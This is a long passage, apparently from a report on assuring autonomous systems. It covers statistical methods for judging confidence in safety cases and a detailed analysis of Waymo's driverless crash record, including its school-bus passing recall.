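A reviewer who has read the shuttle's safety case still has to decide how far to believe it. Traditionally, reviewers use their judgement to go through the doubts and decide whether any that remain are serious. They may record the result simply as "adequate". Two reviewers can easily disagree and have no way to show by how much.

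One simple alternative is to count defeaters. If the company has identified three and resolved all three, the score is 3|3. But the count treats trivial and fatal doubts alike, and it rewards teams for not looking hard for defeaters. A team that found 30 and resolved 27 would appear to have done worse than the shuttle company, although it may well know its system better.

Subjective logic, a more ambitious method, divides opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With r successes and s failures, the usual formulas are:

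belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

With no evidence, uncertainty is 1, and it shrinks as results come in. Herd and Heinemann apply this to a network that detects traffic cones. The network found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. Other rules combine the opinions about sub-claims into an opinion about the claim they support. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) extends these calculations to every element of a case.

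The uncertainty in this formula depends only on the number of results. For the shuttle's 30,000 clean approaches, it is less than 0.0001, whether or not any of them took place in winter. Herd and Heinemann sensibly add uncertainty to allow for doubts about the quality of their data, but somebody has to choose how much to add, so the precise-looking result still depends on judgement.

They also update the opinion while the system is running. With ordinary statistics, one bad result after thousands of good ones would barely change the opinion, so their rule reduces confidence as soon as an indicator crosses its threshold. They tested this in a simulator, where the position of every cone is on record. A real car has no such record and would have to rely on indirect signs that it had missed something.

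In 2017 two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway, reviewed methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments. As evidence that a method worked, its inventors usually offered an example with a plausible result, not an experiment or a study of past cases. Graydon and Holloway constructed examples in which the methods gave implausible results. They concluded that the methods needed more validation before anyone should use them to help decide whether a critical system is safe enough to release.

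Such a calculation can easily go wrong. Suppose a reviewer gives four of the shuttle's sub-claims a confidence of 0.95 and the monitor claim only 0.2. Averaging the five values gives 0.80, which seems high, but taking the lowest gives 0.2 and multiplying them gives 0.16. Whether the shuttle looks safe therefore depends on which rule the reviewer applies to the same evidence.

Graydon and Holloway also complained that the papers they reviewed "present no empirical evidence of scalability". Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, have since estimated how long such assessments take. They estimated that a case with about 350 parts, a typical size among published examples, would take 13 to 26 hours, depending on the method. They assumed that a reviewer needs five minutes on average to assess a piece of evidence. With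 the quickest method, assessing the evidence takes 11 of the 13 hours. If each piece took an hour, that method would take about 134 hours.

Even that would be affordable for a driverless shuttle, so cost is a weaker objection to these methods than doubt about what their results mean. The calculations can still help a team see which evidence matters most to the conclusion, but a regulator should not approve a system because its score is 0.95. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly argue that no single measurement can express confidence in a case, and they use probabilities only alongside a check of the logic and a search for defeaters.

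### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had completed the Nimrod's safety case for the Ministry of Defence the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the safety case should have revealed the danger of fuel reaching a hot pipe, but did not. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. They left about 40 percent of the hazards open and about 30 percent unclassified, and treated the task largely as paperwork.

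This is an example of the confirmation bias Leveson describes. Serious gaps are also easier to overlook in a long safety case. A simulated car on an empty road needs 34 items of evidence and argument, and the case for a real shuttle will be far longer. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have people who know the system write them. He proposed calling them "risk cases" to discourage writers from assuming the conclusion.

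It is hard to say whether safety cases reduce accidents. Leveson complained that most papers about them explained how to write them, or gave the writer's opinion, without examining whether they work. Accident statistics don't settle the question, because safety cases usually come with other reforms. Britain required them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988, but it also gave the industry a new regulator. Civil aviation has done well with software guidelines that leave the safety argument unstated, but those guidelines depend on programs that people can read.

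Researchers could learn something without waiting for accidents by planting known faults in realistic safety cases, such as a test that predates a change to the scanner, and counting how many the reviewers find. They could also give other reviewers the same evidence without the written argument, to see whether the argument helps reviewers find faults or only reassures them.

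## How can confidence grow during a gradual release, and survive updates?

A regulator accepts a safety case at one moment, but the evidence keeps changing afterwards. Miles without incident accumulate, the company adds vehicles, and new software replaces the version the engineers tested. The regulator therefore needs to know how much confidence each stage of a release justifies, and how much of it remains after the next update.

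### Why a short test needs a prior belief

The zero-failure formula gives the chance that a system exactly at the limit would fail the test. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) contrasts this kind of confidence with Bayesian confidence, which is the probability that the system is safe enough, given the test results and whatever else the assessor knows. Regulators usually want Bayesian confidence, which nobody can calculate from test results alone.

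Suppose a system has handled 1,000 cases without failing, and the regulator wants to know whether it fails once in 10,000 cases or once in 100,000. Even the less safe system would produce this record about 90 percent of the time, so the record is only weak evidence that the system is the safer one. Someone who was 90 percent confident beforehand that it was the safer one can now be about 91 percent confident, and someone who was 50 percent confident can be about 52 percent confident.

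Standard Bayesian methods need a complete prior distribution, which states before testing how likely each possible failure probability is. Hardly anyone has evidence detailed enough to justify one. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, warn that assessors may instead choose a prior because it is mathematically convenient. The assessors' result then rests on a belief they cannot defend, even though their arithmetic is correct.

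### The least favourable conclusion

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs and then draws the least favourable conclusion consistent with them and the data. In the simplest case, the assessor has confidence t that the failure probability is at most e. The regulator wants to know whether the failure probability is at most b, which is larger than e. The system then handles n cases without failing.

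Imagine a sceptic who has to accept the assessor's one belief but can fill in the rest. The sceptic reasons as follows.

1. A weight of t must go somewhere between 0 and e. The sceptic puts all of it at e, because that is where a good system is least likely to produce the clean record. The probability of the record there is (1 − e)ⁿ.
2. The remaining weight, 1 − t, goes just above b. The claim is false there, but only barely, so a clean record is still as likely as a bad system can make it, with probability (1 − b)ⁿ. A much worse system would probably have failed already.
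3. Bayes' rule then gives the confidence that the claim is true. It is the weight of the good system that fits the record, divided by the total weight that fits it:

confidence = t(1 − e)ⁿ / [t(1 − e)ⁿ + (1 − t)(1 − b)ⁿ]

In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) build on this result to address more complicated cases.

Suppose t is 0.9, e is one in 100,000 and b is one in 10,000. The odds in favour of the claim start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95 percent confidence. Each clean case multiplies the odds by (1 − e)/(1 − b), or about 1.00009. The system therefore needs ln(19/9)/0.00009, or about 8,300 clean cases, compared with about 30,000 under the zero-failure formula.

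The saving depends heavily on t:

| Prior confidence t | Clean cases needed for 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32,700 |
| 0.8 | 17,300 |
| 0.9 | 8,300 |
| 0.95 | 0 |

The last row needs no testing because the assessor was already 95 percent confident. If an assessor sets t at 0.9 when the evidence justifies only 0.5, then after 8,300 clean cases the assessor will calculate 95 percent confidence when only 68 percent is justified. The method protects a regulator from unjustified details in the prior, but it cannot correct an unjustified t. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, call its conservatism relative because it depends on the stated beliefs, the statistical model and the claim.

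Bishop and colleagues report that a prior belief, held with 90 percent confidence, that driverless cars are 100 times safer than the average American driver would reduce Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles without a death to 69 million. That is still far more than a company can drive before release, and it is hard to see what would justify such a strong belief about a new car.

### What could justify the starting confidence?

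An assessor can base t on independent tests, the quality of the development work, and experience with similar systems. Formal methods for interviewing experts turn such evidence into a probability and reduce some common biases. The evidence must predate the trial, or the assessor would count the same clean cases twice.

Experts can still be badly wrong. Bishop and colleagues recall that the early Space Shuttle software had a one in 67 chance of failing to start properly on each flight, and that the first version of the Ariane 5's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. Both had gone through expensive development and checking.

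Even a small doubt can matter more than the claimed failure rate. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, consider a system whose assessors are 99 percent confident that it fails no more than once in a billion uses. If they are wrong, it might fail once in 1,000. The upper limit on the risk of the next use is then

0.99 × 0.000000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

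or about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed rate. Nearly all of it comes from the 1 percent doubt, so proving a rate of one in a trillion with the same confidence would make practically no difference.

Bishop and colleagues suggest that companies and regulators study how often past safety claims turned out to be wrong, and by how much. This seems the best available basis for t. If nine in ten comparable claims had proved correct, 0.9 would be a reasonable starting point. But driverless cars have a short history, and a regulator would have to decide whether a neural network is comparable to older software. Until such records exist, the regulator should ask for the result at several values of t, as in the table, and be wary of any approval that depends on the highest value.

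### Releasing a few at a time

Companies often release a new system on a small scale and expand if nothing goes wrong. Bishop and colleagues (2022) call this "confidence bootstrapping" and calculate how quickly a company can safely expand. They estimate how much more the system can operate before the chance of a mishap exceeds an agreed limit, rather than estimating a failure rate for all time. They call this amount of further operation the confidence horizon.

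In the simplest model, the assessor has some prior confidence that the system has no dangerous design faults. The horizon is then a fixed multiple of the time the system has already run without a mishap. With 92 percent prior confidence, the assessor can be 95 percent confident that the system will run safely for a further period five times as long as its past operation, but with 82 percent prior confidence, that period is only as long as its past operation.

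Over a short period, a very low failure rate has nearly the same effect as having no faults, which hardly anyone would believe of a driverless car. In one example, the assessor is 80 percent confident that the cars cause no more than one accident per 100 million kilometres, and requires 90 percent confidence that the trial will have no accidents. The company can then run its cars for three times as much driving as they have already completed without an accident. It starts with one car, and after a month without an accident it can run three cars for a month. If they have no accidents either, it has four car-months of experience, enough for 12 more, so it can run nine cars for the third month. After another month without an accident it has 13 car-months, enough to keep nine cars running for another 4.3 months.

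The first month is an exception because there is no past operation to multiply. The method therefore guarantees only the prior confidence of 80 percent, less than the 90 percent the assessor requires, so a safety driver is most useful at the beginning.

A growing fleet also reaches its horizon sooner. If a factory adds cars at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time. A horizon of five times the operation so far then lasts only √6 − 1, or about 1.45, times the time elapsed. After five years that is about 7.2 years, and opening a second factory of the same size at that point would cut it to 5.8. The company can avoid a sudden drop by increasing production in stages.

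Aviation builds confidence in a similar way. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that perhaps 1,000 test flights can support a prediction about a few aircraft over six months, but not about all of the 100 million to one billion flights an airliner type may eventually make. The flights made in those six months then support the next prediction.

Bootstrapping assumes that the system and its use stay the same, that one trip's outcome does not affect another's, and that early trips are representative of later ones. The last assumption can fail because a single test car cannot visit every district where a large fleet will work. Bootstrapping also assumes that there are no mishaps, and a single mishap would destroy the confidence built up so far. Assuming no mishaps is reasonable in the first weeks, but even a car that meets a target of one accident per 100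 million kilometres has about a 10 percent chance of an accident in its first 10 million. Bootstrapping therefore suits the early stages of a release, and regulators need other statistical methods once accidents start to occur.

### Who bears the early risk?

Starting small limits the harm if the prior belief is wrong. Suppose the cars in the example each drive 10,000 kilometres a month and are really 100 times more dangerous than the target. During the first three months, the small fleet would have about a one in eight chance of an accident. A fleet of 1,000 cars would have about 30 accidents over the same period.

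But as far as anyone knows, the early trips are the most dangerous for the people on them. Strigini (2025) gives the example of a passenger on a newly certified airliner. If 90 percent of new models have at most one accident in ten million flights, but 10 percent have one in every 100 flights, the passenger accepts a risk of up to about one in 1,000. Later passengers face a lower estimated risk because earlier ones landed safely.

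Pedestrians in the pilot district cannot opt out of the risk, as passengers can by refusing to board. Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a legal scholar, argue that a net reduction in risk is not enough if it transfers risk from some people to others. A company that tests only in poor neighbourhoods and later sells its service in rich ones would do that, even if total injuries fell. It would be fairer to choose pilot areas that will also benefit from the service, publish the estimated risk and its assumptions, and guarantee compensation. These steps do not show that the risk is acceptable, and the company should not decide that alone.

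### Carrying evidence across an update

An update can invalidate the safety evidence from a long trial, even if it improves part of the system. In a hypothetical example, a driverless car's main network makes 100 dangerous mistakes per million miles and its checker catches 95, so five get through. Engineers retrain the network and halve its mistakes to 50. But the remaining mistakes are harder to detect, and the checker catches only 40, so ten get through and the car is twice as dangerous as before.

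IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, accepts past use as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use have not changed. Salako, Strigini and Zhao consider this too strict. Small changes rarely make a system much less reliable, so the old record is still relevant, though less so than before.

To carry confidence over from the old version, the assessor needs a reason to believe that the new version is no worse. Engineers may have fixed a known fault, added an independent safety monitor or used better development methods. Any of these reasons can turn out to be wrong, since a fix, for example, can introduce a new fault. The assessor should therefore say how confident they are in the improvement, preferably based on how often similar changes have made things worse.

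*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) calculates how much confidence in the new version this belief justifies when the belief holds regardless of how safe the old version actually was. If the old version has an unlimited clean record, confidence in the new one follows the same formula as before, with confidence in the improvement replacing t.

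Suppose the design evidence alone justifies only 50 percent confidence that each version fails no more than once in 100,000 cases, but the engineers are 90 percent confident that the update did no harm. The new version needs 32,700 clean cases if it is tested by itself, but only 8,300 if the old version's record is also counted. However long that record is, the guaranteed confidence on the first day after the update is only 90 percent.

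A slightly different belief can have the opposite effect. Suppose the assessor knows only that systems built by a new method are usually at least as safe as those built by the old one. At first, a good record for the old system raises confidence in its replacement. But in one of the researchers' examples, confidence starts to fall after about 500 million clean cases. By then the old system is probably exceptionally safe, so it is more likely to be one of the rare systems that the new method does not match. An assessor who wrote only "the new version is better" would not distinguish this belief from the previous one.

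A strong belief that a retrained neural network has improved is hard to justify, because its average performance can rise even as it fails cases that the old version handled correctly. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a paper about robots that learn from their own experience, recommends rerunning old tests on each new version and after hardware changes. This catches known mistakes that return, but developers need new tests to find new mistakes.

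### When the driving conditions change

Moving an unchanged system to new conditions raises the same problem. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven safely in a city through autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. Difficult situations make up 14 percent of driving in the first period and 9 percent in the second, so the assessor is 90 percent confident that the car will be at least as safe in the second period. Even so, the researchers estimate that 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and that the benefit of more winter driving levels off. They leave software updates to future work.

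Separating results by condition shows which conditions have little evidence. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested an object-detection network on a public collection of driving images. The network found 65 percent of the more than 24,000 people in the images, and the large sample makes this figure look very precise. In clear daylight the result was also 65 percent. In fog at dawn or dusk, the network found only five of 22 people, and the researchers estimated a rate of 25 percent for those conditions, with much greater uncertainty.

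They then combined the conditions, allowing for the small samples and for doubt about how often each condition occurs. The average was still 65 percent, but the uncertainty was about 21 times as large as when they pooled all the results. A company could use this breakdown to release a car in clear daylight first and collect more evidence before letting it drive in fog. But the method depends on identifying the conditions correctly. When the researchers wrongly labelled some clear-day results as foggy, the network's estimated performance in fog improved.

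### Records that mix two kinds of failure

After a system fails, the assessor needs to know how it failed. A car's checker can fail by braking for no reason or by missing a real danger. In a 2026 study of such checkers, Salako and Muhammad calculate what happens when the records don't distinguish between these two failures.

In one example, the assessor is initially 90 percent confident that the checker makes at most about one wrong decision in nine billion, and believes that neither kind of error can be rarer than one in a million billion. After the checker makes about 900 billion correct decisions, confidence in a slightly weaker claim rises to 95 percent. Confidence falls when the checker then makes one mistake.

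The conservative calculation requires roughly ten billion more correct decisions to restore 95 percent confidence if the assessor does not know which kind of mistake it was, and about ten trillion if the assessor does. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night, each making ten decisions a second, would need 12 days to make ten billion decisions and 32 years to make ten trillion.

Knowing the failure type makes the requirement stricter, odd as that seems, because the sceptic can now imagine a good checker that almost never makes the kind of mistake that occurred but makes the other kind as often as the target allows. If good checkers are like this, one mistake of the rare kind is strong evidence that this checker is not good. A calculation that ignores the failure type leaves this possibility out, so even its most cautious answer is too optimistic.

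With weaker prior knowledge, the gap is infinite. If the assessor knows only a minimum for the two error rates combined, a good checker might be one that never makes one of the two kinds of mistake. A single mistake of that kind rules out that possibility, and no amount of later success can restore confidence. Before any failure, however, the calculations with and without failure types give the same answer, so a company might not notice that its records lack failure types until it needs them.

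An assessor who has only the combined count can calculate the confidence for every possible split between false alarms and missed dangers, and use the lowest result. Recording enough at the time to tell them apart, including the software version, the sensor data and the driving conditions, is better. Salako and Muhammad's results also apply only between significant updates, so a checker that needs 32 years of clean driving to recover will almost certainly be replaced long before then.

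## Does the driverless-car record show better-than-human safety?

Waymo's taxis have by far the longest public record of any driverless cars. This record is strong evidence that they are safer than the average local driver, as measured by injuries, on the American city streets where they operate. It is not yet enough to show whether they reduce deaths, and a fault that made some of the cars drive past stopped school buses did not show up in the crash figures.

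### Three serious crashes instead of 58

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes the percentages by which its crash rates are lower than those of human drivers in the same areas, and the counts below are calculated from those percentages. The intervals come from a Poisson calculation, the usual method for counts of rare events, and treat the human crash rate as known exactly.

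| Crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's cars | Reduction | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95 percent | 85 to 99 percent |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82 percent | 79 to 85 percent |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82 percent | 77 to 85 percent |

The first interval is the widest because it depends on only three crashes. Three crashes would be unsurprising for a fleet that averaged anywhere from one to eight over this distance, but surprising for a fleet that averaged 58.

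Three months earlier, Waymo had reported 220.6 million miles, with about 50 serious crashes expected and three observed. Its cars then drove another 50.7 million miles with no more serious crashes recorded. The count could still rise, because Waymo takes the severity of these crashes from police reports and lists a crash as "unknown" until it obtains the report.

The intervals allow only for chance. If the human rate is wrong, more driving will not correct the comparison.

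### How Waymo calculates the human rate

Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless car that crashed once in 100 miles would be just as safe as they are, yet it would look twice as dangerous if compared with the rate of one crash per 200 miles. Waymo avoids this mistake by counting crashed vehicles instead of crashes. In 2022 the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles driven, but 3.3 crashed vehicles.

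Human drivers and driverless-car companies also report different crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, requires operators of driverless cars to report even minor contact that allegedly causes damage. In 41 percent of the collisions Waymo reports, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour. Human drivers rarely report such bumps, and NHTSA estimates that the police never hear about 32 percent of crashes that injure someone.

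Waymo's main comparisons therefore cover only crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment, and it raises the human injury rate to account for the 32 percent of injury crashes that go unreported. Without this correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.6, but Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74 percent lower. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those comparisons probably understate its advantage.

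To compare its cars with human drivers on similar roads, Waymo uses crash and mileage records from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It cannot adjust for the time of day because the mileage records are annual averages.

The count excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, even if it stopped suddenly and two other cars collided while avoiding it. Police records also leave out human drivers in that position, so the same rule applies to both. But if driverless cars caused more of these crashes than people do, the comparison would not show it.

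### The disagreement over San Francisco

San Francisco accounts for 30 percent of Waymo's miles but 54 percent of the injury crashes expected of human drivers, because the human crash rate there is more than three times the rate in Phoenix. Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes than expected of human drivers in San Francisco, and its figures imply about 73 percent fewer in the other four cities combined.

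An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, found nearly the opposite pattern. The institute published the results in July 2026 in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. Its researchers read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68 percent below human drivers' rate in the same places. The rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

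The overall crash rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix and 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 percent higher, but Collision Repair Mag reports that this figure covers only about 555,000 miles, over which drivers at the four-city average would have about two crashes. One crash more or less would therefore change the Austin result substantially.

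The San Francisco gap is harder to dismiss, though part of it may arise because IIHS's city figures cover every crash that someone would report, while Waymo's cover injuries. If people in San Francisco seldom report minor crashes, human drivers there will look safer in IIHS's figures than they are. Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities. Both analyses favour Waymo, but until somebody reconciles them, citing 90 percent for San Francisco is probably overconfident.

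### Can anyone trust the company's reports?

In response to the criticism that it evaluates its own safety, Waymo points out that it uses crash reports required by law and that anyone can download its data and repeat the calculations. Its researchers have also published their methods in scientific journals. The largest of these studies, Kusano and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles and divides crashes into 11 types. The biggest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

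The newer data follow the same pattern. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes of this type, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers. The reduction was smallest for rear-end crashes, where Waymo's cars had 88 compared with 169 expected for human drivers, partly because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

Peer reviewers can check a study's method, but they cannot easily check whether the company's crash reports are accurate. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared operators' crash descriptions with other entries on the same federal forms. Jang used a language model to judge from each description whether a person would have reported the crash to the police. Of 512 forms that named a police agency, the model answered no for 240, and 237 of those descriptions never mentioned the police. In 26 other cases, the recorded points of contact indicated that the driverless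 car had hit the other vehicle, but the model recognised this from the description in only seven.

This is a weakness in IIHS's study, since its researchers also relied on the descriptions. But even if they missed 46 percent of the reportable crashes, the share Jang's model missed among crashes with a named police agency, Waymo's rate would still be about 40 percent below the human one. Waymo's own injury and airbag counts depend mainly on other entries on the form, so omissions in the descriptions should affect them less.

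Insurance claims are another check, because the people making them have no reason to protect Waymo. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared claims against Waymo's cars with claims against human drivers in the same postal areas. Their first study covered 3.8 million miles and found 76 percent fewer property damage claims against Waymo and no injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the second, which covered 25.3 million miles and found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims.

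These claims depend partly on who was at fault, so a low claims rate is better evidence that the cars meet the no-fault benchmark than that they match an attentive driver. Waymo was also a partner in this research, so the work is less independent than IIHS's.

### Empty taxis, old cars and drunk drivers

A driverless taxi on its way to collect a passenger has nobody inside who could be injured. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) lists this among the limits of IIHS's study, and Jang estimates its effect. Among the crashes Jang compared, 28 percent of those involving driverless cars injured someone, against 66 percent of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the driverless figure rose to 44 percent. Empty cars therefore explain about 42 percent of the gap in how often a crash causes an injury.

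They do not explain most of Waymo's advantage, which comes largely from having fewer crashes. Increasing Waymo's 183 injury crashes by the proportion Jang's figures imply would give about 285, still 72 percent fewer than expected. This is a rough estimate because Jang's data include other companies and end in 2024. Waymo's own reply is better because its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with an airbag deployment fell by the same 82 percent.

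The human average also includes drivers in old cars without automatic braking, and drivers who are drunk or looking at their phones. To account for the old cars, the second Swiss Re study separately compared Waymo with vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo's advantage shrank only slightly, to 86 percent fewer property claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims.

Nobody can make the same comparison with careful drivers because their mileage is unknown. To match Waymo, sober and attentive drivers would need an injury-crash rate 82 percent below the average driver's on the same streets. If their rate were half the average, Waymo's would still be 64 percent lower. Waymo therefore has a good chance of meeting a careful-driver standard on these streets, though its record does not prove it.

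At Waymo's present injury rate, total injuries will fall only if more than about 18 percent of its miles replace human driving. Waymo argues that its service could increase crashes only if it raised total driving by more than 80 percent, but this leaves out passengers who would otherwise have walked or taken a bus.

### Whether old miles count for new software

Waymo's total combines every software version since its driverless service began. If a recent update had made the cars more dangerous, years of earlier driving could hide the change. Waymo replies that researchers commonly group versions when they study safety technology, and that recent miles make up most of the total because the fleet has grown so quickly. It also says it evaluates each release separately.

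Subtracting the March totals from the June totals shows that the cars had about 27 injury crashes in the latest 50.7 million miles, or 0.53 per million, compared with 0.71 per million before that. Late reports could raise the newer figure, and the mix of cities changed. Even so, there is no sign that including older miles made the latest software look safer than it is, at least for injury crashes as a whole.

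### Deaths

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American death rate since 2014 at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles. At that rate, 271.3 million miles of driving would lead to three or four deaths. This estimate is only a guide, because the national figure includes rural roads and freeways, and Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than people killed.

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because, it says, it has not driven far enough for one to be statistically meaningful. But its category of serious injury or worse includes deaths, so at most three of the crashes in that category can have been fatal. Any number from zero to three is compatible with a human death rate. Even with no deaths, Waymo's mileage would fall just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock gave as the minimum for 95 percent confidence.

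If Waymo's cars have 80 percent fewer deaths per mile than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles that Kalra and Paddock used, then about 580 million miles of driving would give an 87 percent chance of showing that their death rate is lower than that of human drivers. At the latest quarterly rate of driving, the cars would reach that total in about a year and a half.

There are indirect reasons for optimism about deaths. Serious injuries have fallen sharply, and the cars avoid drunk driving and speeding. In the reconstructed Chandler crashes, Waymo's simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash. But deaths may not fall in proportion to injuries.

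### Passing the school bus

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights while children get on or off. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo with no safety driver approached a stopped bus from a side street in Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the federal investigation, the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, near the children getting off, and passed the extended stop arm on the far side. NHTSA knew of only this incident, which it learned about from a media report. But because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, it thought earlier cases were likely.

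Waymo explained the cause in the filing published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. It did not cause this behaviour until a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on.

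Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, and the company installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. In December it recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix. The filing lists 12 citations and no collisions. The fault illustrates the difficulty of relying on evidence from before an update, since a change in one part of the software turned an old, apparently harmless feature into a hazard.

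The violations continued after the recall, and by January the Austin school district had documented 23 in total (Education Week, 2026). In one case from the district's complaint, the car passed the bus while a student was still in the road (Government Technology). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo had refused to suspend its service around schools because it believed its fixes were sufficient.

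At least one later violation had a different cause, an error by the person serving as the system's fallback. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for the bus on 12 January. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the stop arms.

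Five other vehicles passed that bus, so Waymo may be no worse than human drivers at stopping for school buses. The filing mentions Waymo's safety board looked at how often people pass school buses illegally, but it does not give the figures. Comparing them requires the share of stopped buses that each group passes, and Waymo has not published how many stopped buses its cars encounter.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall solved the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. NHTSA has not found that the fix failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the total number of incidents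 is confidential and quotes Waymo as saying that it has had no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it.

### What a good average can hide

None of these violations affected Waymo's crash figures, because the cars did not hit anyone. If one of them had seriously injured a child, the count of serious crashes would have risen only from three to four, and the reduction would have fallen from 95 to 93 percent. That change would not have revealed that the cars had a particular problem with school buses.

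Other recalls in 2026 concerned similarly specific situations. In one, NHTSA warned that a car might slow down and then drive into standing water on a higher-speed road. In another, NHTSA said the software could let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. According to NHTSA, Waymo restricted freeway driving, began updating the software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June. Waymo's safety comparison excludes freeways, so its 271.3 million miles of city driving provide almost no evidence about how well the cars drive on freeways.

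On 23 January 2026 a Waymo hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica. It was drop-off time, with other children and a crossing guard nearby, and the child had minor injuries, according to NHTSA. Waymo's cars have injured pedestrians in seven crashes, whereas human drivers would have been expected to do so in about 93. That is an excellent record, but it does not show whether a careful driver would have gone more slowly past that school.

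Regulators therefore need to measure performance separately in situations where a failure could be especially harmful. For example, they could track the share of stopped school buses that the cars pass illegally. They also need the power to restrict the cars in those situations, even if the overall record is good.

### Other companies

Waymo's safety record does not show that its competitors' cars are safe. Chen and Shladover's *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early driverless services in San Francisco with human drivers working for Uber. Waymo's cars crashed less often per mile than the human drivers, while those of Cruise, a General Motors company that has since closed its taxi service, crashed much more often. The comparison included minor crashes and covered only about a million driverless miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million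 for Cruise, but it shows how much crash rates can differ between two companies doing the same job in the same city.

Outsiders cannot make even that comparison for most operators, which must report crashes but usually do not say how far their cars have driven. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) describes Waymo as the only major operator that volunteers its driverless mileage. Jang's study includes every operator because it compares types of crash, which does not require mileage. Without mileage, however, it cannot show whether any operator's cars crash more often than human drivers do.

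Tesla's best-known figures are for a different system, which a human driver must supervise. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) gives about 1.5 million miles per minor collision for this system, against 0.23 million for the average driver. But average drivers often have older cars that lack modern safety features, so manually driven Teslas would be a fairer comparison. The supervising drivers also prevent some crashes, and the figures do not show how many crashes the system would have had without them.

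## Does beating doctors in a study show that a system is safe in a clinic?

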